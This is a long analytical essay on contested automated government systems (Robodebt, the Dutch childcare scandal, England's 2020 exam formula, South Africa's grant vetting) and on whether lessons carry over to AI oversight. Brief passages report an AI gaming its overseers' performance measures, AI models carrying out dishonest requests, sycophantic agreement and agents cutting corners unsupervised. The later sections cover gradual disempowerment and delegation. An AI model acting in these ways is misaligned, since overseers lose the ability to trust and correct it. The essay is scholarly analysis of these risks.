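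The usage records also leave out the people Claude deals with on a user's behalf. A man who receives 50 loving messages that Claude wrote has not rated them and doesn't know that Claude wrote them.

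## Automated decisions that were fought and withdrawn

A programmer who dislikes an AI agent can close it, but people whose benefits or grades depend on a program have to persuade or force somebody else to switch it off. Students in England did this in four days in 2020, while Australians who received false debt notices waited about three years after the press took up their complaints. In South Africa, a court has ruled against automated checks on a poverty grant, but the government has appealed and the case is still open.

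### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money back from people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. It compared their yearly income in tax records with the income they had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight. If the two didn't match and the person could not explain why, a program spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her income for the year is A$16,900, which averages A$650 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), the program calculates that she was overpaid A$275 in each fortnight on benefits. She is billed A$3,575, although she owes nothing. The six-month average that shut out the roofer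 had much the same flaw.

The first objection came from inside the government. According to the Law Society Journal, the Department of Social Services received legal advice in November 2014 that the averaging "did not accord with legislation". A pilot began in April 2015 anyway. Staff had used averaging before, but the new scheme cut back the human investigation that used to come first. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. People had to find payslips from years earlier to prove they owed nothing.

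By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes. According to Victoria Legal Aid, the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended improvements in April 2017, and in June a Senate committee questioned the scheme's legality and recommended putting it on hold. The government kept it going. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal also rejected income averaging in many cases. But the tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so one person's win did not help others.

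In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, represented by Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The agency recalculated the debt as zero and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. A second test case, brought by Deanna Amato, led the government to admit the method was unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

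The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Some refused to pay or won their appeals, but Mamamia reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, heard from the mothers of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

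### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A Dutch family often lost far more. From 2013 the tax authority used a machine-learning model to score childcare allowance applications for the risk of error or fraud. An application with a high score went to an official, who could not see why the score was high. Until 2018 one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

Officials and the law caused most of the harm after that. The authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance from parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, even if only a few hundred euros were missing. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and the authority refused repayment plans to those it classed as fraudsters.

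In 2014, about 300 families in the Eindhoven area were among the first to object, after the authority stopped their payments because they all used the same childminding agency. A fraud team, not a risk score, had picked out the agency. The families' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept fighting, and the national ombudsman took their side in 2017. Two newsrooms and a few members of parliament then forced the authority to release documents it had withheld.

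In October 2019 the highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law that it had upheld for years. The tax authority dropped the risk model in 2020, the same year the data protection regulator found its use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. That December a parliamentary inquiry concluded that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, parliament and judges as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but the state has since recognised more than 40,000.

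SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, was a separate program, though English-language accounts often confuse the two. A court in The Hague stopped it in February 2020.

### England's exam grades

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the British government cancelled A-levels, the exams that largely decide university places in England. Teachers sent in the grade they expected for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected teachers to grade generously, so for most classes it kept their rankings but replaced their grades with a distribution based on the school's results over the previous three years, adjusted for students' earlier exam results.

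Suppose 5% of a school's chemistry students usually get an A, and this year it has 20 chemistry students whose earlier results are similar to those of past students. The formula gives the top-ranked student an A and nobody else, even if three students would have earned one. Classes of five or fewer kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools, where small classes are more common.

Students learned their results on 13 August. The formula had lowered about 39% of roughly 700,000 grades. Parliament's Education Committee had warned in July that the method might be unfair, and Scotland had already withdrawn a similar one on 11 August. Students protested outside the Department for Education, and campaigners threatened to sue. On 17 August Ofqual and the government gave every student the teacher's grade, unless the formula's was higher.

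Ofqual had been right that teachers would grade generously. After the students won, the share of grades at A or above rose to about 38%, from 25% the year before, and some universities had more students than places. This was also unfair, though less so than the algorithm's grades, and hardly anybody protested about it.

### South Africa's vetting system

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults under 60 with almost no income. *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) describes how the government vets applicants. A program checks them against tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and other records, and checks with their banks that no more than R624 came in that month. The bank check doesn't show why the money came in, so a loan or money held for somebody else can count as income.

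In April 2022 the government made applications online-only, let the bank check override the databases when they conflicted, and lowered the income limit from R595 to R350. Within a month, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Because the limit fell at the same time, we can't tell from these figures how many people the automated checks shut out.

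A civil society organisation, the Black Sash, sued that June and won a settlement that raised the limit to R624 but left the vetting in place. In July 2023 the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants brought a wider case, supported, according to the institute, by sworn statements from 79 applicants. They cited a research unit's 2021 estimate that the checks wrongly rejected about 35% of eligible people, because the unemployment data were one to two years out of date and people often moved in and out of work. When the case went to appeal, the two groups put the databases' error rate at 33% and said that the state turned down 99% of appeals against its decisions (Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). These numbers all come from one side of the case, so they are rough guides at best.

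The National Treasury replied that no other method could check incomes as reliably on this scale, and that without the bank check the state would be paying people who did not need the money. Twala agreed that the state may use safeguards, and saw nothing wrong with asking applicants about gifts and other money. But Twala ruled in January 2025 that "income" means regular money from work or investments, and that the government may not use safeguards to save money by excluding eligible people. The court also found the online-only rule unreasonable, since many poor people have no smartphone. According to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), it found the bank and database checks unlawful too.

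The government appealed, which in South Africa normally suspends a court's order. At the hearing on 25 August 2026 it warned that obeying the order could cost up to R139 billion a year, and a judge asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online (Damons (2026), in *South Africa*). Three months later the judges had still not ruled. About 8 million people were receiving the grant, and the policy meant to replace it was on hold until the judgment (Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

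### Why the students won so quickly

| System | In use from | Public objections from | Withdrawn | Time from objection to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | April 2015 (pilot) | Late 2016 | November 2019 | About 3 years |
| Dutch risk model | 2013 | 2014 (to the clawbacks) | 2020 | About 6 years |
| England's A-level formula | 13 August 2020 | The same day | 17 August 2020 | 4 days |
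| South African vetting | May 2020, online-only from April 2022 | June 2022 | Still contested | More than 4 years so far |

English students all got their results on the same morning. They could compare the formula's grade with their teacher's, and the whole country knew that a formula was involved. Robodebt recipients got separate letters about alleged overpayments, so each case looked like a private matter, and many people assumed they had made a mistake years ago. They had to find each other before they could act together on their shared complaint.

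The students also had a deadline, with universities filling places that week, so the government could not wait for an inquiry. It already had a replacement because schools had sent in teachers' grades. South Africa's grant agency, by contrast, would have to open its offices to millions of applicants if it withdrew its automated system.

Going to court takes time and money. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) reports that lawyers in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over an algorithm that had cut disabled people's home care. It isn't worth spending that much to contest a single debt of A$3,575, so claimants depend on legal aid and charities. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government take this work into account when it next reviews legal aid funding. An agency can also drop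 the cases it expects to lose, as happened with Masterton's, and keep pursuing everyone else.

Many A-level students had parents, headteachers and members of parliament to speak for them. But raising their grades also cost the government little, whereas Robodebt was meant to save money and the South African ruling could cost billions. Four cases are too few to tell whether the students won because of who they were or because of what they asked for.

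### Larger collections of cases

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) drew on experts, press reports and official documents to identify 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Governments had stopped 31 of them after putting them into use and nine after a pilot. Another 18 cases were early bans or moratoriums, and three systems never got past development.

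| Factor in the decision | Systems (out of 61) |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

A system can appear in several rows. The most common factor was that officials doubted the system worked, which can happen without public resistance. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, dropped a program for predicting burglaries after inviting an independent review. "Legal action" includes bans as well as lawsuits. In nine of the 19 cases, city councils banned facial recognition or predictive policing.

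Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, including commercial ones, and 24 of the algorithms had been abandoned. They describe six phases, which can overlap or repeat. People discover that the system exists or does harm, gather evidence, publicize it and argue with the system's owner. The owner or an authority then decides whether to repair or abandon the system, and if it is abandoned, somebody has to deal with what it leaves behind.

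Arkansas used to let nurses judge how many hours of home care a disabled person needed, then gave the decision to an algorithm. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, lost 24 of her 56 weekly hours. Nobody in the state government could explain such cuts, and one recipient wrote to ask officials to turn the algorithm off and go back to human assessment. Legal aid lawyers took the state to court, and the state stopped using the algorithm about three years after the cuts began. Officials then had to set up another way of assessing people in a hurry. Three plaintiffs shared a $460,000 settlement, while hundreds of others with similar cuts got nothing.

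Publicity could work much faster. Oregon ended a four-year trial of a child welfare tool two weeks after an Associated Press story about it. Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were withdrawn sooner than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. They also found that standalone systems were withdrawn sooner than those on which other processes depended. The second finding fits Weber and Winner's prediction that a system's connections protect it, but the researchers chose well-documented disputes and did not compare systems with similar error records.

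### The systems nobody fought

Neither collection can show how often people resist. The 61 cancellations would be about 6% of all automated systems if governments in the countries that Redden and colleagues covered had used 1,000 of them, and 0.3% if they had used 20,000. Nobody knows which total is closer, because most governments publish no register of such systems.

The 61 withdrawn systems also don't show what makes resistance succeed. Journalists investigated 24 of them, but they may have investigated just as many systems that survived. Johnson and colleagues included 16 systems that survived, but only ones that somebody had publicly campaigned against. Neither study would include a system that wrongly refuses a few hundred people a year if none of them complains.

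A better study would start with a complete register of systems, follow all of them for ten years, and record errors, complaints and withdrawals. Redden and colleagues recommend public registers for accountability, and researchers need them just as much.

### What people were objecting to

The Dutch parents objected to losing a year's allowance over a small gap in their paperwork, and to officials who treated them as criminals. They can hardly have been resisting automation, since most of them didn't know about the risk model until the scandal was nearly over. Without the model, officials applying the same law would still have ruined many of the same families, though perhaps fewer foreign ones.

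Robodebt's victims objected mainly to the error and to having to disprove it. Automation mattered because it multiplied the letters and removed the check that might have caught the error. In South Africa the dispute is largely about how much the state should spend on poor adults. The applicants asked the court to add the words "or at the offices of the Agency" to the online-only rule, which would leave the website in place. As a fallback, they asked it to suspend the bank check only until the government had fixed the check's faults.

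The English students came closest to rejecting the algorithm itself, and some chanted against it in the street, though very few people protested about being given too high a grade. The students had also spent years preparing for exams, which are another impersonal way of deciding. But an exam marks a student's own work, whereas the formula based her grade partly on how earlier students at her school had done.

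In all four cases, people fought a loss they thought undeserved, not machines in general. Their resistance resembles the countermovements Polanyi described, which did not abolish the labour market. These cases are therefore little evidence of how people would respond to a system that was accurate and generous.

### A right to a human

Legislators have often responded to such cases by promising people a human decision-maker. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A law, a contract or the person's explicit consent can permit such decisions, with safeguards. For contracts and consent, the safeguards include the right to have a human intervene, to give one's point of view and to contest the decision.

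The word "solely" can exclude decisions in which people also take part. The Dutch model only chose files for officials to examine, so a right of this kind would have helped the parents little. In 2020 Ofqual maintained that its formula involved no automated decision-making, because teachers and exam boards took part. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exclusion in December 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score.

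Britain has since rewritten its own data protection rules on automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C has given people the right to be told about a significant automated decision, to make representations, to obtain human intervention and to contest it. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. An applicant therefore loses these rights if a caseworker really considers the program's recommendation before signing. She should keep them if the caseworker signs without thinking, but she would have to find out how the caseworker decided.

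Huq thinks an older rule can partly fill the gap. Since a 1976 case about grammar schools in Tameside, English courts have required public authorities to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before deciding. Huq argues that an authority relying heavily on AI should therefore ask whether the system is suitable and reliable. But a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. The applicant also has to go to court, a burden that Victoria Collins, a British member of parliament, says should not fall on individuals (Open Rights Group's *MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*).

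Australia's royal commission recommended a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed, plain-language notice that a program is involved, publication of the algorithms so that experts can examine them, and a body to audit automated decisions. The government accepted these recommendations at least in principle in 2023 and consulted on a general legal framework in 2024. A change to privacy law, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, will require agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they leave to programs, but it will not entitle anyone to have a decision reviewed by a person.

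### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what rules like these expect of them. He compared 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people use such tools, and concluded that people follow bad advice, reject good advice and can introduce biases of their own. He also thought oversight could make things worse by reassuring the public about a flawed system and shifting blame from the agency and the supplier to the official using it.

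Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. The Polish clerks, who changed fewer than one result in 100, illustrate his worry that oversight can fail. Allegheny County's hotline workers are a partial counterexample, since they caught many of the faulty scores. But they had the caller's account and the original records, and few policies guarantee anything similar. Their example supports Green's call to test oversight in each office.

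A stronger reply is that reviewing a decision after a complaint is a different job from watching a stream of recommendations. The reviewer has one case, a person who says what went wrong, and perhaps a document that the program never received. Such a review works only if the reviewer may consider that document. South Africa's rules barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal, which may help explain why so few appeals succeeded. The government conceded in court that the process was too narrow.

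Robodebt supports both sides. Tribunal members who looked at individual cases saw that averaging did not prove the debts and set them aside. Human review therefore worked for the people who reached it, but the agency kept sending the letters. Similarly, a reviewer in the benefits office who reads the employer's letter can give the roofer his heating allowance, but the next roofer will get the same refusal unless someone counts the successful appeals and has the power to change the rule.

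## Whether the precedents carry over to AI

Lawyers and tribunal members could find Robodebt's mistake by checking payslips by hand, and the British government could drop its exam formula because teachers had already sent in grades. AI models can be much harder to check, and an office that relies on one may have no alternative to fall back on. Writers who look to bureaucracies and markets for guidance about AI disagree about how much these differences matter.

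### Four systems side by side

Five features did much to determine whether people could check an older system, fight it or get rid of it.

| | Bureaucracy | Markets | Earlier algorithms | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on human staff | High, since nothing happens unless officials act | Few officials, but many buyers and sellers | Low in routine cases, though people often enter data or sign | Low and falling, since a model can read, draft and act |
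| Speed | Days to months per case | Milliseconds on exchanges, months for houses | Thousands of cases overnight | Seconds to hours for work that takes people days |
| Breadth of tasks | Wide, but each task needs trained people | Anything with a price | Usually one task per program | Many tasks with one model |
| Ability to check | Files, reasons and appeals, if officials don't hide them | Anyone can see a price, but nobody can trace all its causes | Good for a published formula, worse for a learned score | Easy to rerun on test cases, hard to explain from the inside |
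| Cost of taking authority back | High, because the public can't improvise a replacement | Low for a short halt, high once lending or housing depends on prices | Low with a fallback ready, high without one | Low for one user, high for an office that has lost its staff |

No older system combined AI's breadth and speed with so few staff. A bureaucracy can take on almost any task, but it has to hire people for each one, and those people may object. A credit score is fast, but it can't run a housing office. A county could use one AI model to decide cases in heating allowances, housing and child protection, and to decide the appeals as well. A fault in the model could then affect all four.

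AI is easier to check than a bureaucracy in one respect. An auditor can run a thousand old applications through a model twice, changing only the applicants' names, and see whether the decisions change. She can't do that with caseworkers, who would remember the files.

### Getting used to it

Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, expects people to get used to AI after a difficult few years, as they got used to markets. But the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, whom he quotes, described the birth of the market system as an "agony" that began in the thirteenth century and lasted well into the nineteenth.

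He doesn't expect all objections to fade. Whether people mind an opaque system depends on what they have to do with it. Drivers don't care how an automatic gearbox works. People judged by a system, like the roofer, usually mind its opacity less than its failure to take their circumstances into account. An officer who must decide whether to fire at an aircraft that a machine has labelled hostile needs to know what the machine is bad at. Regulators need to understand the most, and familiarity with a system doesn't reduce that need. The United States created its stock market regulator after the crash of 1929, and imposed new rules after the 2008 financial crisis, which many people blamed on opaque mortgage investments.

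Danzig therefore recommends managing a learning machine like a junior official, with probation, regular audits, and wider responsibilities only after it has performed well. Utah's acne pilot takes roughly this approach.

Part of his comparison is out of date. In 2022 he described machines as finding correlations without understanding causes, and quoted an official who called neural networks "spreadsheets on steroids". AI agents now plan long programming tasks and work out why a program fails, which requires reasoning about causes. This makes AI less like a market, since prices involve no planning. His argument about regulators still holds, and may be stronger for a machine that can plan.

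A more serious problem is that while people in England were getting used to the labour market, Parliament was also passing laws to protect workers. We can't tell from the history whether people stopped objecting because the market had become familiar or because it had become less harsh. If the reforms made the difference, waiting for AI to feel normal will achieve little. Danzig expects regulation, but he worries that there may be too little time to put it in place. Societies developed their controls on bureaucracies and markets over centuries, and AI is spreading much faster.

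### An institution or an actor

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi describe AI as a "social technology" that reorganises relations among people, as markets and bureaucracies do. A person who questions a chatbot is indirectly dealing with the thousands of authors whose texts the model learned from. Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to see large AI models as self-motivated agents in the making.

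All such systems simplify the world by discarding detail, and some people gain from what is discarded. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Suppose the top grade allowed up to 2% dirt. A farmer who delivered grain with 1% dirt got the top price and no more. The owner of the grain elevator could then mix it with an equal amount of cheap grain containing 3% dirt and sell all of it as top grade. Farmers felt robbed but found it hard to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect this difficulty to be worse with AI, because the details a model discards may not match anything people have a word for.

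They also argue that AI can't replace bureaucracy by carrying out orders perfectly, because much of an official's work is choosing between aims that can't be measured on the same scale. The Work Projects Administration, an American jobs agency of the 1930s, had to balance stimulating the economy against helping unemployed people immediately. No amount of computing power could determine the correct balance. This is a good argument that such choices are political, whoever makes them. It doesn't show that an AI model couldn't make them, since officials also make them without a formula.

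The claim that statistical models do badly in unusual cases is weaker for newer systems, which can read a letter like the one from the roofer's employer.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses, rather than only as an instrument of other institutions. They think lawmakers have fallen into an "analogy trap" by regulating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, none of which fits systems that screen job applicants and make trades with little human involvement. They base the proposal on how these systems function and don't claim that AI is conscious or a person. People similarly treat a company as an actor without supposing that it has a mind.

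The two views suit different systems. Grain grading is a good comparison for a score that sorts applicants, but a poor one for an agent that works alone for forty-five minutes towards a goal. People who use such an agent have to ask the same questions they would ask about an employee, such as whether it will cut corners when unsupervised. But calling the agent an actor also makes it easier for a council to blame the AI for a decision that the council chose to delegate.

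### How much time there is

Danzig's worry about time would matter less if AI spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguish inventing methods from developing products and adopting them. They argue that adoption in safety-critical and other consequential fields lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators limit its speed. In slides on the same work, Narayanan adds that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. On this view, people will have time to adapt and can stay in control as they do.

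The evidence from 2026 only partly fits this. The restrictions on Utah's acne pilot are the kind of speed limit Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. But Utah allowed the pilot less than four years after ChatGPT came out, so "decades" looks too long even for some of medicine. Programming has changed much faster, and AI now writes most of Google's new code. Programmers can test code and undo mistakes, and they don't need a licence to have AI write it.

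Human control has lasted better than the slow timetable, though that control has loosened. People still steered or contributed to most code changes at Google DeepMind in late 2026, but Claude Code no longer asks users for permission before each action by default.

Speed limits also depend on institutions that want to keep them. Farrell and Shalizi describe how DOGE, the Trump administration's programme of cuts to the federal bureaucracy, tried to use AI for various open-ended tasks, often very badly. One of the two researchers asked somebody close to DOGE whether firing so many experts would harm national security. The person replied that AI as capable as a human would arrive in 2026, so the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway. A government that thinks this way may dismiss its staff before it has a product that can replace them.

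*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may come gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That seems right, because how fast a technology spreads is a poor guide to what it will eventually replace. A slow start would still help a council, because the council could test a system while its caseworkers were still there.

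### Checking an agent that knows more

Legislatures have long delegated to agencies that know more than they do, and the law has developed ways to check those agencies. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks to American administrative law for rules about delegating to AI. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when delegating a question of major importance. The agency has to announce a proposed rule and consider public comments. Judges who can't tell whether a technical decision is correct can still check that the agency looked at the evidence and gave its real reasons, not ones it thought of afterwards.

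Caputo focuses mainly on using AI to help govern AI. For example, an AI could propose how capable a new model must be before its developer has to run a full set of safety tests, and an accountable person would accept or reject that threshold. He thinks people might need to decide some matters largely by themselves, such as rules for autonomous military AI. The benefits office could use the same approach. The council would set the income limit itself, and the model would apply it and give reasons for each refusal.

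The weak point is the reasons a model gives, because it can write a fluent justification for almost any decision, and that justification may have little to do with how it decided. Human agencies also give reasons that weren't their real ones, but a court can compare those reasons with internal memos. Caputo hopes that researchers will learn to inspect a model's internal workings and written reasoning well enough to give courts a better guarantee that the stated reasons are the real ones than they now get from human agencies. An auditor can already run a simpler test. If the model says the roofer's age made no difference, she can change his age and run the case again.

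Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and the law he borrows from is changing. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the courts' forty-year-old practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, because it thought agencies had too much freedom.

Rost doubts that methods like those used to oversee central banks would work on an AI far more capable than its overseers. Central banks publish minutes, their officials answer questions from legislators, and politicians can eventually replace the banks' leaders. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. But each requires somebody outside the bank who can judge whether the bank is doing well. If nobody can judge an AI's work, Rost argues, all the checks fail together.

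Suppose three checks each miss one bad decision in five. If their errors are independent, all three miss less than 1% of bad decisions (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If they all depend on the same judgment, and so make the same mistakes, all three miss 20%.

Rost distinguishes a system that people can't see into from one whose reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, is an example of the first. Its supplier refused to disclose how it worked, and in 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges keep using it in sentencing if they received warnings about its limits. Disclosure could solve that problem, but it wouldn't help with reasoning beyond human understanding.

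One objection is that Rost's conclusion is built into his method, because he takes his standards from democratic theory and applies them to an AI he has defined as far beyond human abilities. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks largely meet the one for accountability. This shows that the standards can be met, but it doesn't quite answer the objection, because central banks, unlike his AI, aren't incomprehensible by definition.

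Markets are a better counterexample. Nobody can follow all the reasoning behind the price of tin, yet governments regulate markets by their results and stop trading when prices fall too fast. People can therefore control something they don't understand, at least if they can recognise a bad result. Rost's best answer is that a very capable AI could predict how its overseers would measure its performance and influence the figures, which traders can do but a market itself can't.

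His argument is about a future system. With present systems, a caseworker who reads the whole file can often tell whether a decision makes sense, and she is more likely to lack the time to do this than the intelligence. He also gives a warning that applies sooner. If an AI does well in one area, legislators may reasonably vote to give it a second and then a third. Each vote is democratic, but together they can transfer more authority than anyone would have approved at the start.

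### Who prepares the papers

A ruler can lose real authority to an assistant who is no cleverer than he is. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues from the history of imperial China that power tends to move to whoever prepares decisions, even though the ruler keeps the right to make them.

After a major rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors needed to send military orders faster than the civil service could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. According to an official history that Niu quotes, the commissioners who ran this service eventually became more powerful than the chancellor.

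In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister so that he could rule alone. There were far too many documents for one man, so secretaries took over the work. They suggested a reply to each document on an attached slip, and the emperor approved it in red ink. If he disagreed, he had to work out another answer himself, so approving was much easier.

Niu compares the eunuchs to AI systems that choose which documents an official sees, and the secretaries to models that draft decisions. Niu's third comparison is less convincing. Zhao Gao, a chancellor of the Qin dynasty, brought a deer to court, called it a horse and later punished the officials who said it was a deer. Niu likens this to the way models trained on human approval learn to agree with their users. But Zhao Gao was intimidating people who already knew the truth, whereas the user of a flattering chatbot can look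 up the answer without fear of punishment.

The Ming case suggests that revoking a delegation is not always enough to regain control. Abolishing the chief minister did not give the emperor lasting control, because somebody still had to do the minister's work. A council that cancels its AI contract may likewise only transfer real authority to the next supplier or an overworked deputy, unless it also pays for enough people to read the files.

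Niu expects digital administrations to absorb their failures before the public notices them, and looks for signs of this in ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. A 0.1 increase in a country's score on a United Nations index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a drop of about ten percentage points in the chance that a public database recorded any AI incident there the following year. With only ten countries, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The database also includes incidents at private companies, which have little to do with online public services.

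Niu acknowledges that even a precise result would have two explanations. A government that fixes every problem early and one that hides every problem both leave a clean public record. Niu mentions Robodebt as a case where harm built up before the public noticed, but for most of the time the scheme ran, the main obstacle was that ministers didn't act on what was already public.

Subordinates can also manipulate whoever prepares the papers. In Farrell and Shalizi's account, Chinese leaders judged provincial officials by economic growth, so the officials adjusted the statistics. If the leaders ask an AI to report on the officials instead, the officials will try to shape the documents it reads. The AI might then have less real authority than Niu fears, but the leaders wouldn't regain any of it.

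Niu recommends logging the documents that a system found but left out. In the benefits office, such a log might show that the model retrieved the employer's letter and then dropped it to save space. The log would be useful whichever explanation of the clean record is right. Niu also suggests attaching a counterargument to each important draft and making officials look at the evidence before they can approve it. These measures would slow the office down, as Niu intends.

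### Officials who can refuse

Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review) that some disobedience by officials protects liberal democracy, though most theories of delegation treat a disobedient agent as a problem. Officials argue with their superiors, demand reasons and delay orders they think are wrong, which makes it harder for anyone to misuse the state. Livermore fears an "algoarchy", in which algorithms have replaced the institutions where officials can resist in these ways. Keeping a human in each decision would not prevent it if those humans worked alone and only clicked "approve".

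He doesn't oppose every use of algorithms, and thinks Albania's plan for awarding contracts may be defensible because corruption there is a recognised problem. But he points out that even purchasing can be political. Winning contracts may help a new community gain a place in public life, and a program designed to stop favouritism might also prevent that.

Some historical and experimental evidence supports Livermore. American postal officials refused to act against Theodore Roosevelt's opponents, and many English parish officers quietly ignored the New Poor Law. In experiments, Köbis and colleagues found that AI models were much more likely than people to carry out openly dishonest requests.

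But officials often fail to refuse when it matters. Dutch tax officials demanded ruinous repayments for years, and Polish clerks followed profiles that many job centres thought useless. Officials can also obstruct a humane policy, as Kentucky's judges did when they kept demanding money bail from people whom the legislature wanted released. Officials' ability to refuse is a safeguard, but it works best when they have secure jobs, time to think and colleagues who will back them.

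Developers could train AI models to refuse unlawful orders, and a model might do so more consistently than a frightened clerk. The company that trains the model would then largely decide what it refuses. A thousand caseworkers each decide whether to obey, so a minister who wants to overcome their resistance has to persuade or replace many of them. If a single model does their work, he may need to change only one set of instructions.

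Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to control than critics fear, because nobody can steer an opaque model precisely and rival factions will fight over the data and instructions it receives. They may be right, but a system that is hard to steer would be a poor substitute for officials who refuse orders. Officials who object to an order have judged it to be wrong, whereas such a system could garble a lawful order as easily as an unlawful one.

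### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument beyond government offices. They describe a "gradual disempowerment" in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by AI. People influence these systems openly by voting and choosing what to buy, and less visibly because the systems have always needed them to work, think and cooperate. As AI takes over this work, the less visible influence weakens, and Kulveit and colleagues think the open influence can weaken with it.

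*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, finds the paper's point about culture persuasive. Cultures had to keep people economically productive, since a society that stopped producing food would not last. If machines did the work, a culture could neglect its people and still survive.

Weber thought a ruler with a loyal staff and helpless subjects could stop claiming legitimacy. If the staff were AI, the ruler would need the loyalty of far fewer people.

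Governments look after many people whose labour they don't need, such as South Africa's grant recipients and American pensioners. These people had votes, lawyers or relatives, so economic usefulness can't be the only reason institutions serve people. But the South African grant is small, and its campaigners have depended on lawyers, judges and journalists whose work society still needed. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI could do that work too. No precedent in this history shows what would happen then, because whenever one group lost its economic value, most other people kept theirs.

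*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the argument's assumption that present institutions serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. The treatment of the Dutch parents and the Robodebt victims gives reason to doubt this. If institutions are less responsive than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, people have less influence to lose, but they would also find it harder to stop the loss.

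Another reply is that AI might not keep advancing as people lose power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside growing human disempowerment. But AI depends on chip factories, power stations and reasonably stable governments, so progress could stall if the decline of human institutions damaged them. That would not necessarily be good for people, who depend on the same things.

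*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* also describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo that presents the process as a chain. People are slower than AI, so institutions delegate more to it. People then lose the ability to do the work themselves, and resisting becomes increasingly hard. The benefits office went through the first steps when it let its experienced caseworkers retire. Its council could still hire caseworkers from the next county, but not if every county had done the same.
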